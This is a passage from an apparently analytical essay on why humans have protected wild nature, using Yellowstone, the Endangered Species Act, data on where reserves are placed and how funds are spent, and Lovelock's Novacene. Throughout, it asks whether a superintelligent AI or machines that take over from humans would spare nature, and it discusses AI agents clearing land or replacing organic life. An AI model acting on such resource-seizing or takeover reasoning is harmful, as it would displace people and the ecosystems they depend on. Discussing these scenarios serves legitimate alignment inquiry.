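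The Northern Pacific Railroad, which was planning a line through Montana, expected to profit from tourists. A newspaper editor in Helena predicted daily excursion trains and advised Montanans to see Yellowstone before the trains arrived. In *Preserving Nature in the National Parks*, the historian Richard Sellars cites a colleague who credits the railroad's officials with inspiring the park but admits the evidence is fragmentary. Even if the colleague is right, the railroad was selling scenery, so its motive was not to protect ecosystem services.

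### "No pecuniary loss"

Hayden wrote in his report to the House that the whole tract lay above 6,000 feet, had frost in every month and was too cold in winter for cattle. He added that its volcanic mountains probably held no valuable minerals, and that at most 50 square miles of the 55-by-65-mile area, about 1.4 percent, could ever be settled. He concluded that reserving it would be "no pecuniary loss to the Government". Pomeroy gave the Senate dimensions that made the park only half as large, and no senator corrected him.

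The National Park Service's *Yellowstone National Park* reprints the Senate debate, in which only Cornelius Cole of California seriously objected. He said the geysers would remain no matter who owned the land, and that much of the Rocky Mountains would always be "one great park." He also asked why the land needed protection from settlers if nobody could live there.

It was a good question. The land's low value was no reason to protect it, but it meant that little would be lost by doing so, and people's fondness for the geysers was therefore enough. Tollkeepers and souvenir hunters threatened the small areas around the main attractions. Most of the rest faced little danger and would probably have stayed wild for years even if Cole had won.

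Supporters did not promise that the park would be permanent. Trumbull told the Senate that Congress could repeal the law if the park got "in anybody's way". Henry Dawes, who spoke for the bill in the House, said Congress could put the land to another use if a closer survey showed that settlers could use it.

Trumbull also said that nobody lived there, and Dawes said that Indians could no more live there than on the cliffs of Yosemite. But Native people had used the region for some ten thousand years. Some of the Tukudika, a Shoshone people who hunted bighorn sheep, lived in these mountains all year. Other peoples came to hunt and to collect obsidian, a volcanic glass, for their tools. The historian Alfred Runte understates this presence when he writes in National Parks Traveler (2014) that Native people occasionally lived there, if only in summer.

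The act treated anyone who settled in the park without permission as a trespasser whom officials should remove. During the 1870s the government moved the Tukudika to reservations. Philetus Norris, the park's second superintendent, pressed neighboring tribes to stay out, partly so that tourists would feel safe. The government therefore excluded the people who had the clearest material need for Yellowstone.

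### The worthless-lands thesis

Runte made the speeches about useless land central to *National Parks*, a history first published in 1979. He argues that Congress would create a national park only on land that seemed worthless for farming, mining, logging or grazing, and that a park had to remain worthless to survive. He took the word "worthless" from Senator John Conness, who in 1864 asked Congress to give Yosemite Valley to California as a park and described the land as "for all public purposes worthless".

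His best evidence is that Congress gave up park land when it turned out to be valuable. In 1890 it created a reserve of more than 1,500 square miles around Yosemite Valley. In 1905, under pressure from miners, loggers and ranchers, it removed 542 square miles, about a third of the total, and added 113 square miles of high, rugged country. In 1913 it let San Francisco dam the park's Hetch Hetchy Valley for drinking water.

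In the 1880s, promoters repeatedly asked Congress to let them build a railroad across Yellowstone's northeast corner to reach the mines at Cooke City. Congress refused each time, but Runte thinks it did so mainly because the mines were disappointing.

Farmers downstream of Yosemite wanted to protect the mountains that supplied their irrigation water, and the 1890 bill described the area as "reserved forest lands". Runte suspects that this is why Congress accepted such a large reserve there but gave Sequoia, a park for giant trees, only 250 square miles. The surviving records are too thin to confirm it. Another group's need for water later put one of Yosemite's finest valleys under a reservoir.

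Sellars had already criticized the thesis in *National Parks: Worthless Lands or Competing Land Values?* (1983). He pointed out that only about 15 percent of the places the National Park Service manages are called national parks, and that some of the others, including a site near the New York Stock Exchange, occupy extremely expensive land. Even the western parks were valuable for tourism, and would be worth a fortune as sites for vacation homes. Americans had also defeated plans for dams at Echo Park, on the Colorado-Utah border, and in the Grand Canyon. Sellars thought "worthless" had been a sales pitch that Runte took literally.

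In the preface to his second edition, Runte replied that Congress had used the word for land without commercial natural resources and had not been thinking of condominiums. He added that if the speeches were a trick, the speakers must have thought the opposition was strong enough to require one.

A building on Wall Street is weak evidence of why people protect wild nature, but the dams are a serious problem for Runte's rule, because by the 1950s and 1960s Americans were willing to give up some electricity and water storage to save a canyon. The rule fits the early parks much better than the later campaigns. But neither historian says Yellowstone was protected because people needed something its ecosystems supplied.

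### High and far

Runte studied one country, but Joppa and Pfaff (2009) tested a similar idea across 147 countries in *High and Far*. They divided each country into squares one kilometer across and recorded which squares were in protected areas. They also had data on each square's elevation, slope, distance to roads and cities, and suitability for farming, which was scored from climate, soil and terrain. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each characteristic affected a square's chance of being protected, holding the others constant. If a government had placed its reserves at random, none of these characteristics would have predicted where they were.

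| Reserves tend to be on land that is | Countries where this is true | Countries where the opposite is true |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper | 107 | 25 |
| Higher | 88 | 52 |
| Farther from roads | 108 | 26 |
| Farther from cities | 107 | 33 |
| Worse for farming | 76 | 56 |
| In regions with fewer vertebrate species | 80 | 50 |

The table leaves out countries with no clear pattern either way. Five of the six tendencies, including the one toward regions with fewer species, are too strong to be luck, but the tendency to avoid good farmland could be luck. If 132 countries each tossed a coin, about 66 would get heads, and a result between 55 and 77 would not be unusual. Reserves avoid good farmland in 76 countries, which is within that range, and favor steep land in 107, which is far outside it.

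The weak result for farming probably understates how much governments avoided land that farmers wanted, because the farming score already takes slope into account. When a model includes both, slope can absorb some of the effect of poor farmland. Farming is the most common reason to clear land, so the weak result would otherwise seem to count against the worthless-lands thesis.

The strictest reserves were on even higher, steeper and more remote land than the others. Exceptions included the US wildlife refuges, many of which protect breeding birds on low, fertile ground.

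This bias makes parks look more effective than they are. Suppose people clear 2 percent of the forest inside a park and 10 percent outside it, so the park seems to have saved 8 percent of its forest. If they clear only 5 percent of the unprotected forest that is equally steep and remote, the park has saved only 3 percent. Joppa and Pfaff (2010), in *Global protected area impacts*, made this comparison in the same number of countries. Protection reduced clearing in 75 percent of them, but comparing similar land cut the estimated benefit by at least half in about 80 percent.

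*Private protected areas exhibit greater bias towards unproductive land* (Sharma, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that private reserves are even more concentrated on unproductive land than public ones. One likely reason is that a private owner who gives up a harvest bears the loss personally.

Scientists have tried to direct protection to more threatened places, with little success. In *Global prioritization schemes vary in their impact*, Tjaden-McClement, Naidoo and colleagues (2025) examined two famous maps of conservation priorities. One, published in 2000, marked "hotspots" that had many unique plants and had already lost most of their habitat. The other, from 2002, marked the wildest areas left. The researchers compared places marked on each map with similar unmarked places in the same country.

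From 1980 to 2021, protection rose from 5.3 to 12.1 percent of the hotspot land that had a close match, and from 4.4 to 11.3 percent of the comparison areas, so the hotspot map apparently made no difference. In the wild areas, protection grew faster after the map appeared, which added about 322,000 square kilometers of reserves. Governments seem to have followed the scientists' advice where it was cheap to do so. The evidence on hotspots is limited, though, because 86 percent of the hotspot land had no close enough match and was left out.

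None of this quite rules out the service motive. People protected Tobago's ridge and the Catskills, which are high and steep, for their water. Remote locations are harder to explain this way, since flood control, pollination and firewood mostly benefit people nearby or downstream.

### Where people need nature most

In *Mapping the planet’s critical natural assets*, Chaplin-Kramer, Neugarten and colleagues (2022) mapped twelve local benefits, most of them material, such as clean water, flood control, pollination, timber and fish. They then looked for the smallest area in each country that could supply 90 percent of what people now receive. On land this came to 41 million square kilometers, or 30 percent of the total outside Antarctica. About 87 percent of the world's people benefit from these places, but only 16 percent live in them. Protected areas cover 15 percent of the land identified.

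Two years later, many of the same researchers made a second map with ten benefits, including carbon storage, and added enough habitat for 26,709 vertebrate species. In *Mapping the planet’s critical areas for biodiversity and nature’s contributions to people*, Neugarten, Chaplin-Kramer and colleagues (2024) found that this would take 44 percent of the land, and that 18 percent of that area was protected.

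These percentages mean little without a baseline. Protected and conserved areas covered 17.3 percent of the world's land in July 2024, according to Tjaden-McClement and colleagues. If governments had placed them at random, they would have protected about 17 percent of any large category of land, including the land that people need most. If they had put every reserve within the 30 percent of land in the first map, they would have protected 58 percent of that land.

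| Land mapped | Share protected | Expected by chance | Expected if every reserve were on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of all land, for twelve local benefits | 15% | About 17% | 58% |
| 44% of all land, for ten benefits and vertebrate habitat | 18% | About 17% | 39% |

The actual figures are close to what chance would produce. The comparison is slightly rough, because the world had somewhat less protected land when the researchers made the first map, but this difference would not change the result much. Whatever governments intended when they chose sites for reserves, they did not end up favoring the land that people depend on most.

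The land's value to developers seems to have mattered more. Of the land on the second map, 37 percent is also highly suitable for farms, mines, oil and gas, renewable energy or cities, and only 11 percent of that land is protected. Since 18 percent of the whole map is protected, the share for the rest must be about 22 percent. Land whose ecosystems people need is therefore about twice as likely to be protected if developers have less reason to want it.

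There is a similar mismatch on a smaller scale in northern Peru. *Environmental Predictors of Habitat Suitability for Tetragonisca angustula* reports that only 3.1 percent of the land likely to suit this wild stingless bee, a common visitor to flowers, is in protected areas. Good conditions for the bee were about eight times as common outside the reserves as inside.

But parks are only one way to look after land. A strict reserve would stop people from grazing animals or cutting firewood, both among the mapped benefits, and Chaplin-Kramer and colleagues do not recommend fencing off all of this land. New York City protects its water partly by repairing septic tanks, which would not appear on a map of parks. The researchers also did not examine where people have substitutes for these benefits. The maps are therefore good evidence that most of the world's parks were not placed according to need,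 but weaker evidence about how need affects conservation outside parks.

### Sparing land because it does not pay to take it

These results add a third explanation for why wild nature survives, besides people's need for it and their other reasons for valuing it. People have spared much of it because taking it was not worth the effort or expense. The !Kung's game and the fast-swimming rorquals survived for a time for this reason, and in the invented forest, an agent that did not need water left every hectare standing when clearing lost money. Land that is not worth exploiting can stay wild even if nobody cares about it, and if somebody does, turning it into a park costs little.

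On the first test, the decision to create Yellowstone did not depend on a material need. On the second, need accounts for none of Yellowstone, though it may explain part of Yosemite's original size. The third test does not fit well, because there was no need that could end. The reverse happened at Yosemite, where people found uses for protected land and Congress gave up a third of the park and then a valley. Later victories over dams show that such losses could be prevented when enough people objected.

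This kind of sparing weakens as people, or machines, get better at using remote land. Suppose a hectare of crops earns $300 a year before transport, and taking the harvest to the only city costs $2 per kilometer. Farmers will clear land up to 150 kilometers away and leave the rest. If a railroad halves the cost of transport, they can profitably farm up to 300 kilometers away. Because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, the land worth clearing quadruples, even if people value forests as much as before.

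Technology can also shrink the farmed area. If better farming near the city lowers food prices until a distant hectare earns only $150, the boundary shrinks to 75 kilometers at the original transport costs, and three quarters of the farmland can return to forest. Farmers have abandoned poor land in this way in many places, including much of New England. This happens because people can eat only so much. An agent whose demand kept growing would have less reason to give up the distant hectares, and might use them as well as the land near the city.

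The obstacles that protected Yellowstone mostly hindered farmers, ranchers and miners. Frost in July ruins crops but does not harm solar panels, and distance would hinder a machine that can build its own roads less than it hindered a Montana rancher. On Neugarten and colleagues' map, renewable energy already competes for more of the priority land than farming does.

Hayden told Congress that Yellowstone's volcanic origins made valuable minerals unlikely. About a century later, developers became interested in the volcanic heat. According to Runte, a project to tap it just outside the park's southwest corner had been under serious consideration since 1979, despite the risk to the underground water that feeds the geysers.

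## The US Endangered Species Act and species with no known use

The Endangered Species Act, which became law in December 1973, covers animals and plants in danger of extinction, even if they live on valuable land and nobody has found a use for them. Protecting them could cost far more than creating Yellowstone did. Congress created that park after hearing that nobody could farm the land, so it cost little.

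### What Congress said about unknown uses

The U.S. Congress declared in the Act's findings that endangered species have "esthetic, ecological, educational, historical, recreational, and scientific value". The list omits economic value, though Congress had mentioned it in a law on marine mammals the year before. Beauty, education, history and recreation are not material services, but ecological and scientific value can be, for example when a species helps keep a river clean or research on it leads to a drug.

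A House committee made the material argument more directly in its report on the bill, which the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted at length in *TVA v. Hill* (1978). The committee called species "potential resources" and wrote that "[s]heer self-interest impels us to be cautious." Its example was a chemical that regulates human ovulation, which scientists had found in a common plant. They could make the chemical once they had analyzed it, but they would never have tried if the plant had died out first. The committee also asked what cures for cancer might lie in plants that nobody had studied.

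This is a clear appeal to option value. But the committee's example also shows that this value can disappear, since people no longer needed the plant once chemists could copy the compound.

The law fits the argument poorly. According to Mondaq's *Wildlife Agencies Issue Four Proposed Rules To Revert Endangered Species Act Practices*, officials must decide whether to list a species "solely" on data about its condition. Its usefulness therefore doesn't affect the decision. The committee hoped for new drugs mainly from plants, yet the law protects plants less than animals. A landowner may not kill an endangered animal on his land but can usually destroy an endangered plant there. This difference may come more from property law, which treats plants as part of the land, than from anyone's view of their value. Still, if Congress had been worried chiefly about losing medicines, it would have had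 good reason to give plants stronger protection.

The Senate passed its version of the bill by 92 votes to 0, and the House approved the final text by 355 to 4. Members had eagles and whooping cranes in mind, and few expected the law to stop expensive projects. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how much they would have spent to save a species they had never heard of.

### A three-inch fish

In August 1973 the biologist David Etnier found an unfamiliar small fish, the snail darter, in the Little Tennessee River. It ate snails and lived in shallow, fast water. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power agency, was about to turn that stretch of the river into a reservoir by finishing the Tellico Dam. People didn't eat the fish or use it for anything else. Tennessee already had some 85 to 90 species of darter, and biologists were describing about one new darter a year.

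Local people were fighting the dam before anyone knew about the fish. The reservoir would cover 16,500 acres, much of it good farmland, as well as the sites of old Cherokee towns. The farmers had a material interest in the valley, but the new law gave the dam's opponents a stronger case for protecting the fish than for protecting the farms, so they sued to protect the fish.

The Supreme Court ruled for the dam's opponents in 1978 by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger granted that it might seem curious for "a relatively small number of three-inch fish" to stop a nearly finished dam that had cost over $100 million. But he found that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". Congress had kept funding the dam, and in 1977 a House committee said that the Act was never intended to halt such advanced projects, according to Open Casebook. The Court held that this funding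 did not repeal the Act. The Court was interpreting the Act, so its ruling is not evidence that the judges, or most Americans, thought the fish was worth more than the dam.

Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee called the fish "the bane of my existence", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Tiny Endangered Fish Delayed a Dam’s Construction in the 1970s*. Less than five months after the ruling, Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of senior officials who can exempt a project from the Act. People soon nicknamed it the God Squad. According to Mondaq's *Interior Secretary Convenes Endangered Species Committee* (2026), the project must usually have no reasonable alternative, and its benefits must clearly outweigh those of any course that would save the species.

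In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist, pointed out that even ignoring the money already spent, finishing the dam would cost more than it was worth. The committee could therefore spare the darter without putting any value on it. In the invented forest, an agent that didn't need water kept all 1,000 hectares for the same reason.

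Congress had protected the darter without knowing it existed, but it still let TVA finish the dam, even though the dam would destroy the fish's main habitat and cost more than it was worth. In June 1979 the dam's supporters in the House added an exemption for Tellico to an energy and water funding bill. The Senate accepted it in September, President Jimmy Carter signed the bill that month, and TVA closed the gates in November.

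The fish survived. Biologists had already moved some of the darters to the Hiwassee River, and in the 1980s they found more in several other streams. The government reclassified the species from endangered to threatened in 1984 and took it off the list in 2022.

Three years later, *Comparative species delimitation of a biological conservation icon* (Ghezelayagh et al., 2025) concluded from DNA and other evidence that the snail darter is a population of the stargazing darter, a species described in 1886, and not a separate species. Thomas Near, a senior author, told Yale Scientific (*Little Fish Big Dam*, 2025) that he hesitated to publish because of the damage to Etnier's reputation, and that conservationists attacked him online when he did.

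The discovery might not have changed the ruling. Legal Planet's *What Is a Species* (2025) explains that the Act can also protect a subspecies or a distinct population, and the fish might have qualified as either. But the discovery weakens the argument from unknown uses, because a population of a more widespread fish probably has fewer genes found nowhere else.

### The Act in 2026

The Act requires federal agencies to make sure nothing they build, fund or permit is likely to wipe out a listed species. It also forbids anyone, including private landowners, to "take" an endangered animal, which includes harming, hunting or killing it.

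For decades, officials counted destroying habitat as harm if it actually killed or injured the animals living there. They withdrew that definition in a rule that took effect on September 14, 2026, according to National Law Review's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA “Harm” Definition* (2026). The same day, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, Brian Nesvik, told his staff that killing an animal is illegal only if somebody sets out to do it. AP's *Killing endangered wildlife is legal if they aren’t the target* (2026) quotes his example: "Felling a tree is not a take of the bats roosting in it". It would be a take only if somebody felled the tree in order to kill or capture the bats.

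Rescinding the "harm" rule removes much of the Act's force on private land, because people who destroy habitat usually want the timber or the land and don't intend to harm the animals. An AI that wanted land for solar panels would be in the same position. Federal agencies must still avoid approving projects that would wipe out species. Seven lawsuits challenging the rescission were pending in October, according to Mondaq's *Rescission Of The “Harm” Rule*.

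Other new rules give economic costs more weight. National Law Review's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026) reports that species the Service lists as threatened after August 20, 2026 no longer automatically get most of the protections for endangered species. In future critical habitat decisions, the Service must also leave out any area where the benefits of doing so outweigh the benefits of including it, unless leaving it out would lead to the species' extinction.

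On March 31, 2026, the God Squad met for the first time in more than 30 years and unanimously exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico, which the US government now calls the Gulf of America. Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption* explains that the committee must grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security, and he had done so. The members therefore did not have to weigh the oil against the wildlife, which includes Rice's whale. Only a few dozen of these whales remain, according to E&E News' *What God Squad exemption*.

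The exemption came with measures to reduce the harm to wildlife, and oil and gas interests are now challenging the committee's authority to require them. According to Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026), a federal appeals court will hear the case on January 6, 2027. A lower court has dismissed three challenges from environmental groups because it lacked jurisdiction.

### Which species get the money

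A law can cover every species equally, but somebody has to choose where to spend money. *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Cannicci, Guénard and colleagues, 2025) examines about 14,600 conservation projects that governments and conservation groups funded over 25 years. Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species* reports total funding of $1.963 billion and gives most of the shares in the table below. The last row comes from *Who Gets the Lion's Share* (Lee, 2025).

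| Group | Share of the money |
|---|---|
| Vertebrates | 82.9% |
| Plants | 6.6% |
| Invertebrates | 6.6% |
| Fungi and algae | Under 0.2% |
| Projects covering several groups | 3.7% |

Only about 6 percent of threatened species received any of this money, while 29 percent of it went to species of "least concern", those in little danger. Lee reports that seven species of sea turtle took 87 percent of the money for reptiles, although more than a thousand lizards and snakes are threatened. Hughes, Cannicci and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward a more effective funding model for conservation* that research on elephants received over $73.5 million, more than all 12,000 reptile species combined.

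People also help some of the species outside the 6 percent. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* found some documented action for 58.7 percent of threatened species in the animal groups that scientists have assessed thoroughly. This standard is much looser, since a species can benefit from a park or a hunting ban without having a project of its own.

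The European Union's LIFE program, which pays for conservation projects, has a similar bias. *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030* reports that the program spent about €970 million on vertebrates and €150 million on invertebrates. Europe has around 1,800 known vertebrate species and 130,300 known invertebrate species, so this was roughly €539,000 per vertebrate species and €1,150 per invertebrate species.

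A funder who wanted material services would have chosen very differently. Fungi break down dead wood and help trees take up nutrients, yet they received almost nothing. Freshwater mussels filter rivers, but *Grasping at water* says money for freshwater life usually goes to popular fish such as salmon and trout. People do eat those fish, so need may explain some of that spending. It could also explain some of the money for bees. Bees and butterflies share most of the small insect budget, according to an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reacción a "Conservation efforts focus on a few popular species"*.

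Such a funder would not have given the money to the most threatened species either. A species with a few hundred members left rarely does much for people's water or crops, and Kleijn and colleagues found almost no threatened bees on the crops they studied. Actual spending seems to depend instead on whether people like the animal. Davies, Cowley and colleagues (2018), in *Popular interest in vertebrates does not reflect extinction risk*, used internet searches to measure interest in different species and linked that interest to the bias in conservation spending. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the same preference with the panda and the earwig.

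*Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), by the economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman, examined American spending under the Act in its early decades. Just over half the money that officials could assign to particular species went to ten of them, all birds and mammals, including the bald eagle and the grizzly bear. Larger animals got more, and species in greater danger got less than others of similar size and type.

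However, these studies leave out most of the money that people spend on nature for material reasons. New York City has put $2.9 billion into protecting its water, more than the roughly 14,600 species projects received combined. People can evidently raise large sums when they need something from nature, but New York spent its money on land, farms and sewage plants, and hardly any of it was for the sake of a particular species.

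### City life and caring about animals

Surveys by Michael Manfredo, Tara Teel and their colleagues suggest that caring about wildlife does not depend on needing it. If it did, one would expect people who live in cities and buy their food in shops to care least, but the surveys suggest the opposite. *The changing sociocultural context of wildlife conservation* (2020) surveyed 43,949 people across all 50 US states by mail and online. People rated how strongly they agreed with statements about animals. Some expressed what the researchers call domination, the view that wildlife is there for people to use and manage. Others expressed mutualism, the view that animals are part of one's community and deserve care.

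The researchers then sorted people by whether they scored high or low on each scale:

| Type | Domination | Mutualism | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutualist | Low | High | 35% |
| Traditionalist | High | Low | 28% |
| Pluralist | High | High | 21% |
| Distanced | Low | Low | 15% |

States where people were richer, better educated and more urban had more mutualists and fewer traditionalists. People in states with more mutualists were also less willing to have wolves killed. The share of mutualists rose by roughly five percentage points between 2004 and 2018 in the 19 western states where the team had asked similar questions before.

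Manfredo and colleagues think modern life causes the change. In their account, people who no longer worry about food and safety start to want company and belonging, and they begin to see animals as companions. They also meet fewer animals as prey or threats to livestock, and more as pets and characters in films.

This is plausible, but the surveys cannot establish it. Urban states also differ from rural ones in politics, age and religion, any of which could affect attitudes to animals. People who love hunting may choose to live where they can hunt. A pattern among states need not hold among individuals, since a rich state could have many mutualists without its richest residents being the most likely to be mutualists. The two western surveys questioned different people, so migration could explain some of the rise. A better test would follow the same people for years as they moved from farms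 to cities.

Even if the explanation is right, city people still depend on nature but no longer notice it, and they no longer lose sheep to wolves. Their attitudes suggest that people can care about nature without feeling a material need for it, which bears on how much protection would survive if there were no such need. But a mutualist who cares about wolves may not care about mussels, and some mutualists would object to killing the introduced rats that are wiping out a rare seabird.

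### What people say their reasons are

Jeremy Bruskotter, Michael Paul Nelson and John Vucetich asked Americans whether wildlife has value of its own, apart from any use to people, and about four in five agreed. But agreeing required no sacrifice, and people who agreed may also think wildlife is useful.

For *Why conserve biodiversity?* (2018), Pam Berry and colleagues asked scientists, officials and campaigners in nine European countries to rank a set of arguments for conservation from most to least convincing. Only a few arguments could go at the top, so nobody could rank them all highly. Every group ranked a moral argument highly, along with some arguments from intrinsic value and some from ecological value. The groups differed mainly over whether to put nature or people first. The participants worked on conservation, so the result may not apply to the public.

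Many people's reasons for protecting nature are neither instrumental nor intrinsic. A woman may protect a river because her family has always fished there and looking after it is part of who she is. Kai Chan and colleagues, in *Why protect nature?* (2016), call such reasons relational values and argue that the usual choice between the other two misses them. Relational values are not material needs, although the woman's grew out of one.

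People's statements about their motives are weak evidence on their own. Campaigners choose arguments for their audience, as Simpson observed, and survey respondents may want to sound kind. But here people's answers match how they spend money, which is harder to fake. The largest sums for individual species go to animals that people like, and hardly anyone claims to protect elephants in order to get clean water.

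### The value of an unknown cure

Someone could reply that a weaker form of the service motive was always present, since species keep ecosystems working and any of them might prove useful. On this view, Congress protected the snail darter out of self-interest, much as a person insures a house that will probably never burn down.

To estimate how much such insurance is worth, suppose each of 250,000 plant species has the same small chance, *p*, of containing a cure worth $1 billion. Losing one species does harm only if that species has the cure and none of the others does, which has a probability of *p* × (1 − *p*)^249,999. If *p* is high, some other plant probably has the cure too, and if it is very low, probably no plant does. This probability is highest when *p* is 1 in 250,000, where it is about 1 in 680,000. Insuring against the loss of one plant species is therefore worth at most about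 $1,500.

If there were a hundred such cures to find, the figure would be $150,000, so the estimate depends heavily on guesses. In 1996, Simpson, Roger Sedjo and John Reid calculated the value more carefully and, even with favorable assumptions, got less than $10,000 for one more species. Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small replied in 2000 that drug companies do not search at random, so the most promising species could be worth far more. That is a good reason to protect plants related to known sources of medicine, but it gives little reason to protect a small fish with 85 related species in the same state.

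Ecological value is a stronger reason to protect whole habitats than single rare species because, as Morrow pointed out, a species can disappear without changing any ecosystem that people rely on. Chase's *A Law for All Seasons* quotes the Act's statement of purpose, which refers to "the ecosystems upon which endangered species and threatened species depend" rather than ecosystems that people depend on.

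Option value probably helped in 1973, when it let members of Congress who did not care about snails vote for the Act on grounds of self-interest. But the bill passed so easily that it would almost certainly have passed without this argument. The argument also had little influence once protection became expensive. In 1979 Congress exempted the dam without waiting to learn whether the darter's genes had any use, and the committee that had earlier refused the exemption relied on the dam's poor economics. An AI might have its own reasons to want the information in species' genes, but possible uses were a minor motive for the people who wrote and enforced this law.

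On the first test, the Act did not depend on a material need, though a possible future need gave it some support. On the second, option value in principle covers every species, more than in any earlier case, but for most of them it is too weak to justify much protection.

The third test can't be answered clearly, because there was no definite need that could end. The closest thing to a substitute came in the 1990s, when many drug companies cut back their search for compounds in nature and turned to large collections of synthetic chemicals. If the Act had depended on hope of new medicines, somebody should have proposed weakening it then for that reason, but nobody seems to have. Politicians have attacked it mostly because protecting species gets in the way of things people want more, such as the dam in 1979 and oil in 2026.

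## James Lovelock's claim that machines would need a cool planet

James Lovelock, a British scientist and inventor who died in 2022, thought that machines would need living things as a whole, because life keeps the Earth cool. If he was right, a superintelligence would share much of the human motive to preserve nature for the services it provides. It still would not need most of the species that the Endangered Species Act covers, and the members of Congress who passed the act did not need them either.

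Lovelock made this argument in his 2019 book *Novacene*. The title is his name for an age in which electronic beings that design and build themselves take over from people. He called them cyborgs, although they have no flesh. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), which he adapted from the book, he writes that the cyborgs will need people "and the whole organic world" to regulate the climate. He therefore expects no war between humans and machines.

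His reasoning has four steps:

1. The sun is slowly getting brighter.
2. Living things offset this by taking carbon dioxide out of the air.
3. If the Earth's average temperature reached about 47°C, the heating would become irreversible and even machines could not survive it.
4. Machines will therefore protect living things, including people, for their own sake.

Lovelock himself qualified this conclusion, writing that machines would need the living world "initially at least". He also told Powell (2019), in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, that beings who think 10,000 times faster than people may not worry about a danger so far away. At that speed, a century would feel like a million years. Powell (2019), in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, adds that the machines might later replace plants with solar-powered equivalents,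 and quotes him as saying that "organic Gaia will probably die."

### A planet that regulates itself

Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia theory in the 1970s. It holds that living things, air, oceans and rocks form one system that keeps the Earth fit for life. A skeptical review of *Novacene* in the London Review of Books describes the model that Lovelock and Andrew Watson built in 1983 to show how this could happen. On their imaginary planet, Daisyworld, black daisies absorb sunlight and do best in the cold, while white daisies reflect it and do best in the heat. As the planet's sun brightens, white daisies spread and cool the surface without any plan or purpose.

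In *James Lovelock's Gloomy Vision* (RealClimate, 2006), a climate scientist separates a weak version of the Gaia theory from a strong one. The weak version, which Earth scientists no longer dispute, holds that natural feedbacks keep the Earth's chemistry stable and that life plays a part in many of them. The strong version holds that life regulates the planet for its own good. It is hard to see how such regulation could evolve, since an organism that spent energy on the common good would lose out to a selfish one.

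The argument about machines depends only on the weak version, plus the claim that the cooling would fail without life. Watson later offered a less reassuring explanation for the Earth's long stability. On this account, complex life could have evolved only on a planet whose climate happened to stay stable, so people were bound to find themselves on one. The past stability is then not evidence that life can be relied on to keep the planet cool.

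### How fast the sun is brightening

Lovelock was right about the sun. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, use a standard formula in which sunlight grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.38*t* / 4.55), where *t* is the time from now in billions of years. It will be about 9 percent stronger in a billion years. They then ran a three-dimensional climate model at several future dates:

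| Time from now | Sunlight compared with today | Average temperature if carbon dioxide stays at 400 parts per million | Carbon dioxide that would keep the average near 15°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100% | 15°C | 400 ppm |
| 0.5 billion years | 104% | 23°C | 135 ppm |
| 1 billion years | 109% | 28°C | 34 ppm |
| 1.5 billion years | 114% | 36°C | 6 ppm |
| 2 billion years | 120% | 75°C | 0.45 ppm |

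If carbon dioxide stayed at its present level, the average temperature would pass 47°C in about 1.6 billion years. Other estimates of how long plants can last vary. In 1982, Lovelock and Michael Whitfield calculated that most plants would run out of carbon dioxide in 100 million years. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) estimates that plants could last up to 1.86 billion years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) reports that large swings in volcanic activity could kill them within a billion years.

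Even the shortest of these periods is far too long to affect what an AI does in the next few centuries. Appleyard, who edited the book, says in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* that Lovelock expected the Novacene to last only about a century. The sun will brighten by less than a millionth of one percent in that time. The greenhouse gases people have already added to the atmosphere trap as much extra heat as about 130 million years of brightening will supply.

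In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, Lovelock also discusses a nearer danger. He argues that an asteroid or a giant eruption could kill so much life that the survivors would be unable to bring carbon dioxide down again. He wanted to keep the Earth cool so that it could survive such an accident. This is a better reason for machines to care now, but it depends on how much of the cooling is due to life.

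### Rocks that remove carbon without life

Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which dissolves in rain and makes it slightly acidic. The rain slowly dissolves silicate rocks, rivers carry the products to the sea, and the carbon ends up on the seabed as calcium carbonate. Rocks dissolve faster in a warmer climate, so the process removes more carbon dioxide when the Earth heats up and less when it cools. This adjustment takes about half a million years.

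Lovelock cited the chalk cliffs of southern England, made of the shells of tiny plankton, as proof that life had put the carbon there. But Haqq-Misra and Wolf note that calcium carbonate would settle on the seabed even without life, once enough of it had built up in the water. The RealClimate writer likewise objects that life can influence these reactions but that they "do not really require it".

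Plants speed up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Their roots make the soil more acidic and hold it in place, and Graham and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that rocks dissolve 2 to 10 times faster as a result. Without plants, between a tenth and a half of this removal would therefore continue at today's temperature and carbon dioxide level. Carbon dioxide would build up until the hotter climate and more acidic rain sped up weathering enough to make up the difference.

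Graham and colleagues' model can be used to estimate roughly how hot that would be. In the model, rocks dissolve at a rate proportional to e^(Δ*T*/*T*ₑ) × *C*^β, where Δ*T* is the warming and *C* is the carbon dioxide level as a multiple of its preindustrial level. The estimate here uses 35°C for *T*ₑ and 0.5 for β, both within the ranges they consider realistic, and assumes that each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the Earth by 3°C.

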